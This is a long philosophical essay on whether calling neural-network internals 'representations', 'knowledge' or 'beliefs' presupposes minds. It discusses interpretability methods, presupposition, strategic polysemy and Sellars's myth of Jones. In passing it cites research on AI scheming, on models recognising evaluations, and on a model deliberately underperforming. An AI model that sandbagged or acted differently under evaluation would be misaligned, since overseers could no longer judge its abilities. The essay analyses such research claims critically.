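# Whether calling neural network internals representations or beliefs presupposes cognitive states

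## Neural network internals and the words researchers use for them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next. Its developers design the training process that produces its abilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind those abilities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out these mechanisms. They record the numbers a network computes while it processes a text, change some of them, and see what happens to the output.

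Researchers often describe their findings in words that people ordinarily apply to minds. They write that an internal state "represents" a bridge, or that a network "knows" a statement is false, "plans" a rhyme or "decides" to write an acronym. Philosophers call such words intentional vocabulary, meaning words that describe a state as being about something. How literally to take them matters in practice. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system believing a war has occurred is very different from it having a war as its goal. A safety researcher who hopes to distinguish the two by examining the network's internals is assuming that something in the network corresponds to "believe" and something else to "goal".

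### From text to activations to the next word

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the basic steps a language model takes to process text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At first, a token such as "class" gets the same vector in every sentence. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which revises them.

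In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, a layer typically does its revising in two stages. The attention stage adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it, and the weighting depends on the context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information about "class" into the vector for "it". A block of artificial neurons then works on each vector by itself. Every neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, and the block adds its results back into the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary,

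$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1}),$$

so that after "To be or not to" the token "be" should come out with a high value. Software picks a token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text.

A network's weights stay the same once training has ended. Its activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer for a particular input, so they change with the input. Chalmers connects this with an older philosophical distinction between standing beliefs and current judgments. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, though they are not making that judgment at the time. He suggests that a network's weights would encode standing beliefs and its activations would encode current judgments.

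Developers first train a model to predict tokens, then train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. A training objective shapes what a model does but doesn't fully describe it. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a model was trained to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all there is to describe. To learn which computations the training has produced, researchers have to study the trained network.

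Studying a neural network one neuron at a time has limited use because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One hypothesis, superposition, is that a network has more features than neurons. A feature here is a component of the activations that researchers take to stand for one property, and it may be a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons. A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions at right angles to each other, but if the directions may overlap a little, the number that fit grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes some interference between features, which stays manageable if few of them are active at once.

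### Probes, interventions, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with grammatical number. Researchers collect sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, run them through the model, and save the activation vector *h* at some layer. In its simplest form, the probe is a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, which they adjust until *w·h + b* is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the probe also correctly classifies sentences that were not in its training data, the activations carry information about number that generalises. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses this information.

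To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change an activation and watch the output. The bluntest version is ablation, which removes something. In 2022 experiments that Millière and Buckner cite, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations. The model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it had been using that information.

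Activation patching restores activations that have been corrupted. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues used it in 2022. They gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", and restored the clean activations at different layers to see which restorations brought "Paris" back. The last layer before the output mattered most, as expected. Certain activations in a middle layer came next, which suggests that this layer is important for recalling the fact. A third intervention, steering, amplifies or adds a chosen direction while the model runs.

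Probes and patching are both limited because the researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidates. It is a second, smaller network with two layers, which researchers train to take in an activation vector and reproduce it as output. Its middle layer has an enormous number of units but must leave nearly all of them at zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from a handful of units. Researchers hope that each unit will mean one thing. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues applied the method in 2024 to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. By Chalmers's rough figures, the model's residual stream held somewhat more than 10,000 numbers per token, and the largest autoencoder recoded them with 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One unit was most active on text and pictures of the Golden Gate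 Bridge, though other bridges could activate it too. When the researchers turned up the corresponding direction, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, but this count is somewhat uncertain because Claude did the interpreting.

Circuit tracing is used to study how such features act on one another to produce an output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it by examining how an 18-layer model completes the acronym of a made-up organisation. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG".

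They begin with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a transcoder, which learns to imitate the outputs of the model's neuron blocks using sparse features. With the transcoder in place of those blocks they have a replacement model, whose top choice of next token matches the original's on about half of the test prompts. That is not good enough to study one prompt closely. So for each prompt they add corrections for whatever the transcoder missed, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values, until the outputs agree exactly. Then they draw a graph. Its nodes are mostly active features, and the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the strength

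$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting it to the target. The incoming edges of a feature sum to its input, before a threshold decides whether it becomes active. A full graph can have millions of edges, so they prune it, typically to a tenth of the nodes at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour explained.

For the acronym, the pruned graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the right initial in the right position, then to a feature labeled "say DAG", then to the output. The labels are the researchers' summaries of what a feature responds to or promotes. Ameisen and colleagues also perturb features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph, because the replacement model could produce the right answer by the wrong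 mechanism. Across prompts, the general pattern of effects matches the graph, with some deviations. The method freezes attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it.

### Information, representation and belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, to represent them or stand for them. The term has little to do with intending in the everyday sense. A memory of lunch and a fear of missing it have intentionality, just as an intention to have lunch does. The philosopher Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. If he was right, calling an activation a representation, in the full sense of the word, implies that it is mental.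 Many later philosophers have tried to explain representation in terms that would allow simpler things to represent.

A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, which is what a whole sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) entry gives the form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and someone else might fear or believe the same proposition. Most of what a sparse autoencoder finds is less than a full proposition. Chalmers notes that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even identifying a complete proposition would not show whether the system treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

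With these terms in hand it is possible to separate three claims that interpretability papers tend to run together.

The most modest claim is that a state carries information. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, mentions the sense in which clouds mean rain and smoke means fire. This requires only a reliable connection, such as the one a successful probe shows between an activation and the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. If smoke from a theatre's fog machine makes the audience believe there is a fire, only the audience is mistaken.

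*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends using "representation" for an internal component whose function is to carry content about something outside the system and so to drive suitable behaviour. The component is the vehicle, and what it represents is the content. A representation in this sense can be wrong about what it represents, and what gives an activation such a function is contested. Machine learning researchers also use the word much more loosely, for any intermediate pattern of activation. Williams and colleagues presume that researchers chose the word because they took such patterns to encode something the network could use, but "the representation at layer 12" may refer only to the activation values at that layer.

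Belief requires more than representation does. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north also points downwards, so the magnets guide the bacteria into deeper water, away from the oxygen-rich surface that is toxic to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, the philosopher Fred Dretske was willing to say that the magnets represent where the safe water lies, but he denied that the bacteria believe anything. He thought belief required many such systems, integrated with one another, partly learned, and poised to guide behaviour, though he considered exactly how many to be a question of terminology. Someone who disagrees with him about where belief starts can still accept that it takes more than one representation. Belief also ordinarily belongs to a whole creature, whereas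 information and representation can belong to a part of it.

### What researchers write and what they measured

Millière and Buckner, surveying the evidence on grammar, conclude that "LLMs represent syntactic features". Their conclusion rests on probes and causal interventions of the kind described above, which show that the information is present and that the output depends on it. By their own account, these tests do not yet show that the state can be correct or incorrect about its subject matter. Showing that requires a theory of what the state is for.

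Ameisen and colleagues write of the acronym prompt that "the model also needs to decide to output an acronym". They measured that features with labels like "in an acronym" were active and had positive edges to the output. "Decide" normally suggests that someone weighed one option against another, but a feature can contribute positively to an output's score without any such weighing.

Sharkey and colleagues write that if an AI outperforms human-designed tools in some science, as in predicting protein structures, this suggests that "the AI system is representing something about the world" that people do not yet know. They infer this inner state from good performance, without measuring any activations, and researchers would have to study the network's internals to confirm it.

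Chalmers uses the boldest wording, about a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello. Probes could detect from the activations whether there was a black tile on square e4. When researchers altered the activations to correspond to a white tile there, the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile. In effect, Chalmers writes, "the system has propositional attitudes modeling the board". The evidence is of the same type as the evidence about grammar, a probe and then an intervention, but Chalmers attributes attitudes to the system rather than only representations. (He means a minimal kind of attitude, which even a thermostat could have.) Stronger wording is therefore not a reliable sign of stronger evidence. Azaria and Mitchell called their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* on the basis of probes for truth, and Williams and colleagues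 ask whether anyone should accept that title at face value.

Millière and Buckner map most of the answers to whether such sentences report facts about cognition or facts about activations in borrowed words. Some critics hold that ascribing beliefs to a language model is a category error that mistakes a machine for a person. Fictionalists regard the ascription as a pretence that is useful in conversation and commits nobody to the existence of the beliefs. Others read "represents" as a technical term for what a component does in a computation, with no mind implied. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representations inside these models is strong, but that it remains debatable whether any of them are beliefs. Chalmers proposes "generalized" propositional attitudes, defined so that a system can have them without having a mind. Interpretationists say that a model has beliefs if ascribing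 them best explains its behaviour. Cappelen and Dever go furthest. They argue that people reliably and literally describe these models as answering questions, and that whoever is justified in saying so is equally justified in ascribing the beliefs and intentions that answering a question involves.

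## What a speaker is committed to by saying that a network knows or believes

A researcher who writes that a model "knows that it is being evaluated" also claims that an evaluation is going on, which is not a claim about the model's internals. Linguists have a simple test for identifying such claims, and it gives different results for "knows", "believes" and "represents".

### What survives a denial, a question and an "if"

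A sentence entails whatever must be true if the sentence is true. "The model answered both questions correctly" entails that the model answered at least one of them correctly. The denial of that sentence does not entail this, since a model that did not answer both correctly may have got both wrong. A presupposition, however, can survive denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) entry describes it as information that speakers mark as taken for granted, separate from the main content. To find one, linguists deny the sentence, turn it into a question or put it after "if", and check what the speaker still seems to assume. They say that the surviving assumption "projects".

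Here is the test applied to "knows":

- The model does not know that it is being evaluated.
- Does the model know that it is being evaluated?
- If the model knows that it is being evaluated, it will behave well.

Someone who says that a model knows it is being evaluated, someone who denies this, and someone who asks whether it is true all seem to assume that the model is being evaluated. Linguists call verbs like "know" factive. Karttunen's *Presuppositions* reproduces a well-known list of presupposition triggers that credits factive verbs to a 1971 paper by Kiparsky and Kiparsky. Not everything that "knows" entails is presupposed. On the standard philosophical account, knowing something entails believing it, but a model that doesn't know it is being evaluated may have no view on the matter.

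A speaker who says that a model "believes", rather than "knows", that it is being evaluated is not committed to saying that it is. A model in everyday use could believe that it is being evaluated and be wrong.

If a representation can be mistaken, "This direction represents that the subject is plural" doesn't commit the speaker to a plural subject either. It does if "represents" only means "carries the information", as smoke means fire. "This smoke means that there is a fire" entails that there is a fire. But it doesn't presuppose one, because a speaker can deny the sentence, turn it into a question, or put it in an if-clause without being committed to a fire.

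Because "knows" is factive, two copies of a model can have exactly the same activations and differ in what they know. If one copy is in an evaluation and the other is talking to a customer, only the first can know that it is being evaluated. No probe could show which copy that is, because the difference lies outside the network.

The test also exposes less obvious assumptions. The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper on probes for truth, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, may lead readers to dispute whether an internal state can know anything. But someone who replies "No, it doesn't know when it's lying" still accepts that the model sometimes lies, and lying ordinarily involves saying what one believes to be false. Similarly, asking "Did the edit change the model's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?" assumes that there was a belief to change, and saying "The model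 stopped believing it" assumes that the model used to believe it. Karttunen's list also includes verbs of change, with a 1954 paper by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars among the sources. Authors who use such phrases can commit themselves to a model's having beliefs without arguing that it has any.

The source of these assumptions has long been disputed. *The Myth of Semantic Presupposition* (Boër and Lycan 1976) rejects a special semantic relation of presupposition and tries to account for the cases with entailment, conversational implicature and related notions. *Preconditions and Projection* (Roberts and Simons 2023) argues that factive verbs have no presupposition written into their meaning, and that their projection is predictable from other details of what they mean. The paper still accepts that projection occurs and tries to explain it. On either account, a researcher who writes "the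 model knows that p" should expect readers to take this to imply that p is true.

### The kind of thing that can believe

"The model believes that p" arguably presupposes that the model is the kind of thing that can have beliefs. This idea comes from work on category mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Category Mistakes* (Magidor 2025) gives the example "The theory of relativity is eating breakfast", which is odd in a different way from a plain falsehood such as "2 + 2 = 5". Its negation, "The theory of relativity is not eating breakfast", is odd as well. The entry's notes cite Asher (2011) and Magidor (2013), who defend in detail a presuppositional approach, on which such a sentence goes wrong because something it takes for granted is false. "The king of France is bald" goes wrong for the same general reason, as there is no king of France.

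If "believes" works like this, it would explain why people who think networks cannot have beliefs find it awkward to say so. "No, the model does not believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" suggests that the model has the right answer. To avoid suggesting this, the critic has to cancel the assumption explicitly: "It doesn't believe that, because it isn't the kind of thing that believes." Similarly, one can say that the king of France is not bald because there is no king of France.

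The case is not conclusive, because "Stones don't believe anything" sounds true. Perhaps being able to believe is only an ordinary entailment of "believes", and ascribing a belief to a stone is false. Other philosophers hold that category mistakes have no truth value, or no meaning. Magidor objects to the view that they have no meaning. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that the categories involved can be as specific as types of fruit, which the general rules for combining words are unlikely to track. Figurative speech is also full of category mistakes, and it is hard to see how a listener could work out the figurative meaning of a sentence that had no literal meaning.

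None of this settles which things can have beliefs, or whether a part of a system can have them. A speaker who says that a network believes something assumes that networks can have beliefs, and that assumption needs its own defence.

### Four things an author might mean

The projection test also leaves open how literally an author means the verb. Take "The model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia."

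A literal statement that a model believes a proposition is true if the model has the same attitude to that proposition as a person who believes it. The attitude need not have the same physical basis in both. What else it requires depends on what belief is, so nobody can check the statement against the model's activations without adopting at least part of a theory of belief.

An author may instead have redefined the word. Suppose a paper stipulates that a model "believes" a statement if a truth probe scores the statement above 0.5 and lowering that score makes the model stop asserting it. Two measurements then settle whether the model "believes" the statement, regardless of whether it has a mind. Older AI programs provide precedents. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a review of programs that keep records of their own reasoning, identifies labels such as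 "Infer" and "Pose Question" in the program Meta-AQUA and notes that such labels may have precise technical definitions.

A driver who says that the satnav "thinks we're in a field" usually means only that it is behaving as if it thought so. An author who means the Sydney sentence this way is right if the model behaves, over some range of situations, as a believer would. It should name Sydney when someone asks where to find the Australian parliament, for instance. The literal claim could still be false. (Some philosophers hold that behaving like this reliably enough is what believing consists in, which would bring the two readings together.)

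Finally, the author may not have decided among these three readings. The fairest way to treat the sentence then is to call it true if it is true on all three, and false if it is false on all three. If the model passes the probe test but has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, the readings disagree, so we can't say whether the author was right.

### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about the names AI researchers gave to parts of their programs. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, himself above all. McDermott said the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. He called names like UNDERSTAND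 "wishful mnemonics". According to Ireson-Paine's summary of McDermott's essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does.

One defence of these names is that everyone knows they are shorthand. When the lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, said that it "thought it would win" only towards the end of a match, he presumably wasn't confused about how it worked. Mitchell accepts this but thinks the shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts see their own systems. Her example is "learn". A person who has learned something can usually apply it in new contexts, but the machine-learning systems of the time often could not. She does not measure the effect on experts, so that half of her claim is a plausible suspicion.

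Interpretability researchers are in a somewhat better position than McDermott's programmer because they usually look at what a feature responds to before naming it, so a label like "say DAG" has some evidence behind it. His exercise is still worth doing. Suppose a paper reports finding a model's "belief direction". If the direction is renamed G0034, the finding might be that G0034 is higher for true statements than for false ones, and that lowering it makes the model call more true statements false. A reader who would not conclude from this description that the model has beliefs should not conclude it from the original wording either.

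### Glosslighting, and what a disclaimer can do

McDermott worried that researchers would fool themselves. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) are more concerned with words that mean one thing to specialists and another to everyone else. A word is polysemous if it has several related meanings, which is usually harmless because context makes clear which one is meant. Polysemy becomes strategic when a speaker conveys different meanings to different audiences, or conveys one meaning while remaining able to deny it. They use "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight", for the use of a technically redefined or ambiguous term to evoke its familiar meaning while keeping the technical one to fall back on if somebody objects. They think glosslighting need not be deliberate, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

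LaCroix and colleagues give "introspection" as an example. The word ordinarily means attending to one's own thoughts and feelings, but in one technical use, a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model cannot work out, even with access to the first model's training data. LaCroix and colleagues point out that papers on introspection often put "introspect" in scare quotes, which keeps the word's psychological force while distancing the paper from its implications. They quote a footnote by Ji-An and colleagues, who say they use terms such as "thought" and "metacognition" without implying human-like neural mechanisms, consciousness or philosophical equivalence with people.

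This footnote excludes some literal readings but does not say which of the remaining ones is meant, so a reader still can't tell what would make the sentences false. LaCroix and colleagues object instead that disclaimers do not remove the responsibility for misleading people. A footnote does little to stop non-specialists from taking a word in its everyday sense, even when authors can foresee that they will. Titles make this worse. The paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, calls it an open question whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says that the prompting "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

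An established word is also hard to object to. Someone who says "Language models don't hallucinate" will seem to claim that they don't make things up, which is false. A speaker who objects only to the word has to explain a good deal first, as does a critic who wants to deny that models have beliefs.

LaCroix and colleagues show convincingly that the double meanings exist. Their evidence that the words cause hype is mostly quotations from papers and headlines. These show that journalists repeat the words, but not how much readers' opinions would change if journalists used different ones. Some of the suggested replacements are also less neutral than they look. For example, they describe introspection literally as a model merely producing text that resembles descriptions of its internal states, without accessing those states. Whether this is true is an empirical question, which researchers are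 trying to answer with experiments on introspection. McDermott's placeholder name, G0034, at least leaves that question open.

### When redefining a word is harmless

Scientists often redefine ordinary words. In physics, for example, a person who holds a heavy suitcase still does no work on it. LaCroix and colleagues agree that the practice is normal. They cite the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a scientific replacement for an everyday concept should be similar to the original, exact, fruitful and simple, and that researchers should say which everyday sense they are trying to capture. P. F. Strawson objected that replacing the concept just changes the subject. As an example of useful borrowing, LaCroix and colleagues describe how researchers took "reward" and "learning" from behaviourist psychology into computer science, and the resulting algorithms later helped neuroscientists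 explain the activity of dopamine neurons.

A word can also lose its original connotations with use. McDermott complained that an early program called the General Problem Solver (GPS) had caused needless excitement, and proposed the name "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. But he conceded that "GPS" had become "a colorless term" (quoted on the C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* page). "Attention" in transformers may be losing its connotations too, since few specialists would infer from the name that a model notices things.

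Redefining a word fails when an author draws a conclusion that follows only from its ordinary meaning. Suppose the paper that defined "believes" by a probe and an intervention reports a model that asserts a statement while the probe scores it as false. This result supports the claim that the model asserted something it did not "believe", but not yet the claim that it lied, because a lie takes an intention to deceive and the definition doesn't mention intentions. Authors can catch most mistakes of this kind by replacing the word with its definition wherever it occurs and checking whether the argument still works.

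The definition can also drop factivity, the requirement that what is known must be true. LaCroix and colleagues translate "knowledge" as "statistical association or memorised text". Memorised text can be false, so on this definition a model can know that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Most readers will assume that "knows" is still factive unless the author tells them otherwise.

A definition that works among specialists may still fail with other audiences. LaCroix and colleagues give the example of "fitness" in evolutionary biology, a word whose everyday associations affected how the public received Darwin's ideas, with terrible social consequences. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such terms can be useful shorthand if authors state their scope and distinguish comparisons of function from claims about underlying capacities. These conditions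 seem right for a methods section but are harder to meet in a headline.

### Rewriting an overclaim

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) give advice on mentalistic wording in *Lessons from a Chimp*, their critique of research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend). They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers thought she had combined two signs into a new name, but they had no estimate of how often such a pairing would occur by chance.

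Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to work out what a mental word implies and to be cautious where the evidence doesn't establish it. They don't advise banning such words, which they consider hard to avoid and often reasonable. Deception, for example, requires an agent to mislead another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth, so an experiment that shows only the false information hasn't shown deception. They illustrate the difficulty themselves when they write that a model told to underperform gives wrong answers "even though it clearly knows the answer". Their evidence is that the model gives the right answer under other instructions.

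*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* reports that models did better than chance when asked whether transcripts of conversations came from evaluations. Summerfield and colleagues object that this confuses telling transcripts apart with "first-person subjective experience". They compare it to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort indoor from outdoor photographs. The comparison is a good one, but the objection doesn't need to appeal to experience. Classifying a transcript is different from recognising one's own situation, and a system might do the latter without experiencing anything. The models were being evaluated on every trial, including those where the correct answer was that the transcript did not come from an evaluation.

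The title could be rewritten in each of the four readings:

| Reading | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Literal | Language models often know that they themselves are being evaluated, as a student sitting an exam knows it. |
| Redefined | We say that a model "knows" a transcript's origin if it classifies such transcripts more accurately than chance. By this definition, the models we tested know it. |
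| As-if | During evaluations, language models often behave as if they knew that they were being evaluated. |
| Undecided | Language models can often tell evaluation transcripts from others. We leave open whether they know, in any sense, when they are being evaluated. |

The transcript test supports the redefined sentence, though "classifies" would work as well as "knows" in it. The test also supports the first half of the undecided sentence. Testing the as-if sentence requires a different experiment, in which researchers vary whether a model is being evaluated and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Even a clear result would leave the literal sentence in doubt, because a model could respond to some feature typical of test prompts without representing its own situation.

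## Sellars on thoughts as inner states modelled on speech

Wilfrid Sellars (1956), in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, used a story to explain what people literally ascribe to someone when they say that he is thinking. In the story, a community with no concept of a thought acquires one when a man called Jones invents a theory about what goes on inside his neighbours. Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, judged that no other philosophical science fiction of that half-century had affected epistemology and the philosophy of mind as much. An interpretability researcher who posits an inner state to explain a model's answers is in a position somewhat like Jones's.

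Sellars wanted to explain how each person can have a special way of knowing their own thoughts while other people can know about them too. Gilbert Ryle had argued that it is a category mistake to look for hidden episodes behind intelligent behaviour, because calling someone's behaviour intelligent describes what they do and would do. Sellars suspected that this account was circular, since people who try to say what makes non-habitual behaviour intelligent end up saying that the person was thinking. He also denied that thoughts are just words people say aloud or imagine hearing, because people think far more often than they do either. He defended the older view that thoughts are inner episodes, but without assuming, as its defenders often had, that people always know what they are thinking or that a thought is something one feels, like an itch.

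### A language for public things

The people in the story start with a language Sellars calls Rylean, which describes only public objects and their public properties. They can say that a berry is red or that Dick is running. They also have words like "not", "all" and "if", and can say what would happen in other circumstances, for example that Dick would run if a bear came. They think, but they have no concept of thinking.

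Sellars then gives them a way to talk about what utterances mean. They can now say that Dick's shout is about a bear and that what he said is true, whereas before they could treat the shout only as a noise with causes and effects, or as a sign that a bear was near. People also describe thoughts as being about things and as true or false, so Sellars concluded that talk about the meaning of words might be the source of talk about what thoughts are about.

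Sellars insists that a statement about meaning is not shorthand for a statement about causes and effects. If an English speaker says that "Es regnet" means it is raining, a listener can infer that Germans say "Es regnet" in roughly the circumstances in which English speakers say "It is raining", and with similar results. Sellars accepts that the statement has to imply this to be useful, but the speaker hasn't described those circumstances or results. Tripodi explains in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* that, for Sellars, the speaker holds up a familiar sentence as a sample and claims that the foreign one does the same job.

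The same point applies to the claim "this direction represents that the subject is plural". If Sellars is right, this claim means that the direction's role in the network is similar to the role of "the subject is plural" in English. Probes and interventions can provide evidence for the claim, but a researcher who listed every cause and effect of activation along the direction would still need to defend the comparison.

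### Jones and his theory

Next, the community learns to explain what it can observe by positing things it cannot. Sellars's example is the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the pressure and temperature of a gas by the behaviour of its molecules. He uses it to answer Ryle. It is a category mistake to think that the inflammability of wood is a secret burning inside it, but not to say that still air contains moving molecules that nobody can see. So talk of unobserved inner episodes can be respectable.

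Theorists usually begin with something familiar, which Sellars calls a model, and suppose that the unobserved things resemble it. A physicist might picture molecules as tiny billiard balls, for instance, but then has to add that molecules are not coloured or polished. Sellars calls such additions the commentary. They limit the analogy, though not precisely or in every respect.

Jones notices that his neighbours act intelligently when they are silent as well as when they talk their way through a task. A hungry woman says "Here is an edible object" and eats it. The next day she finds another and eats it without a word. Jones proposes that her eating had the same kind of cause on both days, an inner episode resembling the utterance. On his theory, this episode and her hunger made her eat even on the first day, and the spoken sentence was only the episode's outward result. He calls such episodes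 thoughts.

Jones models thoughts on speech, so he can describe them in the terms he already uses for speech. The woman's thought means that here is an edible object, and it is true or false. In his commentary, Jones adds that this inner speech involves no hidden tongue and makes no sound. Sellars also warns against confusing it with imagined words or with any sort of experience. Jones doesn't yet have a concept of either, and he posits thoughts only because they explain what people do.

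Jones teaches the theory to everyone. When Tom sees Dick behaving in a way that supports it, he can now say "Dick is thinking that p". Dick can look at the same behaviour and say "I am thinking that p". Jones then trains Dick by applauding when he says this and his behaviour strongly supports it, and frowning when his behaviour doesn't. It turns out that Dick can learn to give fairly reliable reports of his thoughts without watching his own behaviour.

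Sellars uses this account to explain how thoughts can be private. Dick can report his own thoughts in a way that Tom can't, but he uses a concept that he and Tom learned together. Dick's behaviour also remains evidence for what he is thinking, as the behaviour of a gas is evidence about its molecules. Sellars avoids saying that the concept of a thought is simply a theoretical concept, because people now use it to report their thoughts as well as to explain behaviour.

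### What Jones's evidence leaves open

Sellars describes Jones as a forerunner of behaviourism, even though Jones posits invisible episodes. Sellars distinguishes two doctrines with that name. Philosophical behaviourism is the claim that the meaning of ordinary mental words can be analysed in terms of overt behaviour. Methodological behaviourism is a policy of building a science of psychology by constructing new concepts from scratch to explain observable behaviour. Its followers need not take a view on what "believe" means in ordinary conversation, or deny that people can introspect.

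Jones draws all his evidence from behaviour, but he does not define a thought as a pattern of behaviour. Sellars thought many psychologists were too strict in believing that they had to define every new term by what they could observe. He pointed out that physics and chemistry had not developed under such a rule.

Both sides of the argument about networks sometimes miss this distinction. Researchers' claims can go beyond the outputs and activations they measure, just as a claim about molecules goes beyond the readings on a pressure gauge, though a critic may object that they can't. But researchers can't treat the same test results as both the definition of a belief and evidence for one. If a paper defines "believes" by a probe and an intervention, passing those tests implies nothing further about the model. If the paper posits a belief as Jones would, the same results are evidence for something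 that may not exist.

Jones's theory also leaves open what thoughts are made of. He knows nothing about nerves, and his theory can succeed without that knowledge. Sellars imagines chemists who develop a good theory before anyone has noticed electricity or magnetism, and only later find that some of the things they posited belong to electromagnetic theory. In the same way, thoughts might "turn out" to be events in the brain. Sellars mentions that many people already expected to identify them with events in the cortex that work rather like a calculating machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* entry calls his theory of thinking proto-functionalist. Functionalists hold that something is a thought because of what it does, whatever it is made of.

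On Sellars's account, the fact that a network contains nothing but numbers is no objection to ascribing thoughts to it. He added, however, that scientists hope eventually to fit their theories together, and that the meaning of a word for a posited thing includes what they reasonably expect that thing to turn out to be. People who say "thought" today generally expect to find a brain, so applying the term to a network changes one of the word's associations, even if the theory permits it.

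### Chisholm's objection

Roderick Chisholm thought, contrary to Sellars, that language gets its meaning from thought. Chisholm's *The Primacy of the Intentional* illustrates this view with the German word "Pferd", which refers to horses in so far as people use it to express thoughts about horses. He had put the point to Sellars in a correspondence published in 1958, which Rosenthal (2025) quotes in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*. Thoughts would be about things even without language, Chisholm wrote, but "nothing would be intentional were it not for the fact that thoughts are intentional". He also asked whether the people in Sellars's myth wouldn't see, if they considered their own statements about meaning, that these entail statements about the speakers' thoughts.

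Sellars agreed that thoughts come first and speech expresses them, as in Jones's theory. But he denied that people need the concept of a thought before they can understand what it is for an utterance to mean something. In *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity*, Marras therefore takes his claim to be about the order in which people conceive of things, not the order in which things depend on one another. Similarly, molecules produce the pressure of a gas, but people understood pressure before they understood molecules.

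Rosenthal replies to Chisholm's question about entailment that once people have accepted Jones's theory, statements about what a speaker means entail statements about thoughts. This is because, on that theory, speech expresses thoughts. After people have used the theory for generations, the inference is second nature and seems always to have been available.

Everyone agrees that a parrot that says "It's raining" doesn't mean that it is raining. Chisholm would say this is because the parrot has no such thought, whereas Sellars can say it is because the parrot does nothing else with the sentence, such as concluding that the ground will be wet or taking the sentence back when the sky clears. For this reason, Marras specifies that the speech in question is intelligent and "nonparroting". If Chisholm is right, a researcher cannot start from the meaning of what a language model says and infer that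 it has thoughts, because the model would already need thoughts to mean anything. If Sellars is right, the researcher can first ask how the model uses its sentences.

### Has Dick become like other people?

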